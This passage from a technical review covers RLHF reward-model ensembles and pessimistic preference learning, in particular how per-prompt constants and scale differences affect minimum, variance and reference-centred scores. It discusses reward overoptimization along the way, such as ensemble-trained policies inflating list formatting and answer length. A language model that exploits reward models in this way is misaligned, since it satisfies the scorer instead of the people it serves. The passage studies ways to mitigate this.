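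The raw scores likely worked in part because the five models were trained almost identically. They started from the same pretrained network and used the same data, differing only in the order of the data and the random starting values of the final layer, so their constants may have been similar. Constants also cannot explain all of the measured variance. It nearly tripled during training under mean optimization with clean labels, but a constant that depends only on the prompt does not change with the answers.

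Caution also had only a small advantage over plain averaging in win rate. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter reward models, best-of-n answers chosen using the mean beat those chosen using single models 57.8% of the time. The win rate was 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty, and these differences are well within the spread between single models.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, identified the problem of constants explicitly. If reward models choose different values of C(x), they write, "order statistics like median and minimum are meaningless". Their remedy is a penalty during training, equal to a small number η = 0.01 times

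(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the other. (The printed objective adds this to a log-likelihood to be maximized, which would reward large sums, so the sign is presumably a misprint.)

If the two scores are m + Δ/2 and m − Δ/2, their sum is 2m, so the penalty pulls the midpoint m towards zero and leaves the difference Δ unchanged. If a prompt has several pairs, adding a constant to all its scores reduces the penalty most when the constant is minus the average score of the compared answers. A score of zero then represents a typical answer in the preference data. The penalty is only a soft constraint, and how well it centres the scores for a new prompt depends on how well the network generalizes. It also doesn't equalize the models' scales.

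Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The table shows how often best-of-n answers beat the starting model's answers, according to a larger reward model. Each ensemble combines five reward models of the largest size, each from a different pretraining run.

| Rule | Summaries, n = 64 | Dialogue, n = 32 |
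|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The mean did best, although the minimum and the mean minus standard deviation were slightly ahead on summaries with the smallest reward models. The mean is also the only ensemble rule in the table whose choice does not depend on the constants. Either the penalty left some mismatch between the zero points, or caution made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues report no run without the penalty, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

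Other results from the same study do not depend on scale or offset. Given 16 candidate summaries, two of the largest reward models with different pretraining picked the same one 40% of the time, while two with the same pretraining did so 57% of the time. An ensemble needs such disagreement about rankings to be usefully cautious.

Sometimes all the reward models in the ensemble made the same mistake. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue data were formatted as lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the answers were. Summaries doubled in length. Normalization cannot fix this, because it does not change how any model ranks the answers.

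### Subtracting a reference

Theorists had encountered the constants earlier in 2023, while proving guarantees for pessimistic preference learning. These methods collect the reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, and choose the policy with the best worst case across them. If the constants were unrestricted, every policy's worst case would be minus infinity. If rewards have a lower limit, the constants can still lower the worst case as far as that limit allows.

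Subtracting the average reward of a reference policy cancels the constants, as long as the evaluated policy and the reference policy answer the same prompts. BROIL's baseline difference cancels offsets in much the same way.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that in some problems, choosing the best answer under the most likely reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1, however much data there is. The loss of a pessimistic version shrinks like 1/√n with n comparisons if the data cover the good answers.

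To pin down the weights, they require them to sum to zero and limit their length. Their planner also subtracts a reference vector v from the policy's average features. Let θ̂ be the most likely weights and f the policy's average features. If the plausible weights form an ellipsoid around θ̂, the worst case is

θ̂·(f − v) − ρ × length of (f − v),

where ρ is the size of the ellipsoid. The length counts a direction heavily if the compared answers seldom differed along it. A feature with the same value for every answer to a prompt never differs, so the data say nothing about its weight. Without v, this feature adds to every policy's uncertainty. If v is the average feature vector of a reference policy on the same prompts, the feature cancels.

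Zhu and colleagues mention that their results extend to comparisons between answers to different prompts. Such comparisons would be unusual, but they would constrain the differences between the prompts' constants. If the comparisons connected all the prompts, only one constant would remain for the whole reward model.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow general reward functions, including neural networks. They keep every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed distance of the maximum. They subtract the average reward of a reference distribution over trajectories, because the data limit uncertainty about the difference between two trajectories' rewards but not about either reward alone. They recommend using the distribution that produced one of the two trajectories in each comparison as the reference, which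 makes sense because the data directly measure differences from it.

### How the choice of reference changes the penalty

As in BROIL's grid, the choice of reference determines which uncertainty matters. Suppose labellers have often compared two short answers, A and B, and two long answers, C and D, but have rarely compared a short answer with a long one. They estimate that B beats A by 1 and D beats C by 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that C beats A by 1.5 with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are independent. Each answer's score in the table is its estimated advantage over the reference minus the standard deviation of that advantage.

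| Reference | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.49 |
| C | −3.50 | −2.51 | 0 | 0.80 |
| A or C with equal chance | −1.75 | −0.77 | −0.25 | 0.73 |

The labellers' comparisons are the same in every row, but the planner picks the better short answer, B, when A is the reference and the better long answer, D, when C is the reference. With the mixed reference, all four answers have a penalty of about 1, so the planner picks the one with the highest estimate.

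Later papers make the same choice by specifying a policy whose reward is subtracted. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) uses a "baseline policy". It also replaces the set of plausible rewards with a penalty for fitting the comparisons badly, which makes the search more practical. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024), or VPO, uses a "calibration policy" and describes choosing this policy as a way to further regularize behaviour.

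The formula for the best policy shows where that regularization comes from. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + τ log Z(x).

The best achievable value for prompt x, after the KL penalty, is τ log Z(x). Subtracting the calibration policy's average reward cancels this term and leaves

−τ × average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the calibration policy's answers.

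When VPO learns from a fixed dataset, it is pessimistic and makes this quantity small, which trains the language model to give the calibration answers a higher probability. The reference was introduced to remove an arbitrary constant, but here it also determines which answers the model learns to imitate. When the model can collect new comparisons, VPO reverses the sign, which pushes the model away from those answers and encourages exploration.

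### UA-PbRL and its imaginary opponent

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, train a CVaR policy from a fixed set of preferences. Their method, UA-PbRL, is meant to be cautious about trajectories that labellers have rarely compared. It is mainly for robot tasks, but they also test it on language models.

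They fix the offset by assuming that the rewards of all trajectories sum to zero. A trajectory's reward is then the log odds that it beats an average one. They put a Beta prior with parameters *a* and *b* on the probability of that win. In the formula for the most probable reward, this prior has the same effect as adding *a* wins and *b* losses against an opponent whose reward is zero. That opponent is enough to fix the offset, and the update rule does not actually force the rewards to sum to zero.

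The extra losses also keep the scale finite. A trajectory with w wins and l losses against average opponents has a most probable reward of log((a + w)/(b + l)). With a uniform prior (a = b = 1), three wins out of three give log 4, or about 1.39, and thirty out of thirty give log 31, or about 3.43. Without a prior, both rewards would be infinite.

UA-PbRL learns a and b for each trajectory from the same comparisons it uses in the likelihood, so it can count evidence twice. If the prior already includes the three wins, then a = 4 and b = 1, and counting them again in the likelihood gives a reward of log 7, the same as six wins under a uniform prior. Rarely compared trajectories then appear to have more evidence behind them than they do.

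It is also unclear how well the spread of the learned rewards represents a posterior. A network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the reward at each step, and training minimizes the squared distance between the sampled total and the most probable total. Once the update rule has converged, that loss is lowest when the standard deviation is zero. Any remaining spread would have to come from early stopping, dropout, or imperfect training.

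The method also draws a new reward at each step instead of drawing a whole reward function once, so the policy's CVaR is taken over these separate draws combined with chance in the environment. Over 100 steps, independent errors with standard deviation 1 give the total a standard deviation of 10, while an error of the same size shared by every step would give 100. Arbitrary offsets therefore mostly average out. Real uncertainty about what people want mostly averages out too, even though it should be shared across steps, since a person who minds one step on the grass will mind the next one too.

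In simulated tasks with noisy, risky regions, UA-PbRL kept away from those regions. In one maze it spent 5 steps per episode in the risky region, compared with 98 to 172 for four other methods, and earned about the same average reward as the best of them. In a task with a four-legged robot, it spent 22 steps in the risky region, compared with 44 with a uniform prior and 53 with a risk-neutral objective. The uniform-prior comparison is one of the few experiments that change the prior and measure the resulting cautious policy, but it replaces a separate prior for each trajectory with a single fixed one, so it does not isolate the effect of the prior's width. The simulated preference labels also discouraged spending time in the risky region.

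Xu and colleagues fine-tuned language models with 1.1 and 8 billion parameters on preferences about safety and helpfulness. They report fewer harmful answers than with ordinary RLHF on 280 prompts covering 14 kinds of harm, as judged by GPT-4o. They did not vary the zero point or scale of the rewards.

### Centring in current methods

Centring also appears in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a monograph from October 2026. The book presents VPO and states that VPO's calibrated value does not change when the reward shifts by a different amount for each prompt.

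The recent method that deals most directly with the constants is PEPO, from *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026). PEPO builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's implied score is τ log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), which measures how much training has raised the answer's probability.

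PEPO splits the comparisons into equal parts and trains one language model on each. For every prompt, it subtracts each model's average implied score on answers from the other parts before taking the minimum across models. Barla and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the result does not overestimate how much better an answer is than the average answer in the data. Their guarantee applies when there are finitely many prompts and answers. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, because when one answer nearly always wins, it is hard to estimate from comparisons how much better it is.

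The correction needs other answers to the same prompt, and a new prompt from a user has none. But even without the correction, implied scores have a definite zero, because probabilities sum to one and so the average of exp(score/τ) over the starting model's answers is always 1. This is a version of the log normalizer from inverse reward design, with each answer weighted by its probability under the starting model. The argument for PEPO's sampling procedure also leaves out the correction when comparing the models' probabilities, though rescaling by a constant for each prompt would fix this.

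In tests on general instructions, PEPO's answers beat the starting model's 76.1% of the time for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 87.2% for a Mistral model with 7 billion. The better of two other pessimistic methods reached 70.7% and 82.8%. Ordinary DPO improved for a few passes over the data and then declined, while PEPO levelled off. PEPO needed an ensemble of only two or three models. Larger ensembles made the Mistral results worse because each member trained on a smaller part of the data. The main comparisons do not include PEPO without the correction, so they show that the whole method works but not how much centring contributes.

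### Better uncertainty estimates do not choose a zero

Much other recent work improves uncertainty estimates without addressing whether scores are comparable. *RewardUQ* (2026) provides a common test of reward models' accuracy and uncertainty estimates, but leaves training language models on those reward models out of scope. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a posterior over the reward from a few examples. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) connects its training penalty to planning for the worst reward near the most likely one.

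Hahami and colleagues point out that an ordinary reward model gives no estimate of uncertainty, and that the quality of a pessimistic score depends on the posterior used to compute it. They suggest using an ensemble or a Bayesian last layer, which keeps a Gaussian posterior over the network's final weights. They also want the variance to track the model's epistemic uncertainty, and recommend training on labellers' degrees of confidence instead of plain wins and losses.

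Even a perfectly calibrated variance can be the wrong one to subtract, because the variance of a raw score includes uncertainty about C(x), which does not affect which answer is better. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes several ensemble methods that penalize this raw variance. A planner could instead use the variance of the difference between an answer's score and the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. An ensemble can do this by subtracting each model's score for the reference answer before computing the variance across models. A Bayesian last layer can do it by subtracting the reference answer's features before computing the variance. Neither calculation requires new data, but a method that stores only one variance per answer cannot perform it.

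How much caution to apply is also an open choice. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one language model whose CVaR level users can adjust while it runs. On three benchmarks, this model closely matched models trained separately for each level. But the paper notes that no field using CVaR seems to have an accepted procedure for choosing the level.

### Scale after centring

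Subtracting a reference score does not change each reward model's scale. The minimum across the models therefore still tends to come from the model with the smallest scale when answers are better than the reference, and from the one with the largest scale when they are worse. If labellers rarely contradict each other, their comparisons barely limit the scale, so it also depends on the length of training and the strength of regularization.

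The methods above limit differences in scale mostly by treating all models alike. Coste and colleagues gave every model the same data and settings, and PEPO gives each one an equal share of the comparisons. This should keep the scales close, but less reliably when the models were pretrained differently, and Eisenstein and colleagues found ensembles of such models the most useful. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation for a given prompt would equalize the scales, but it would also exaggerate trivial preferences, as in GRPO.
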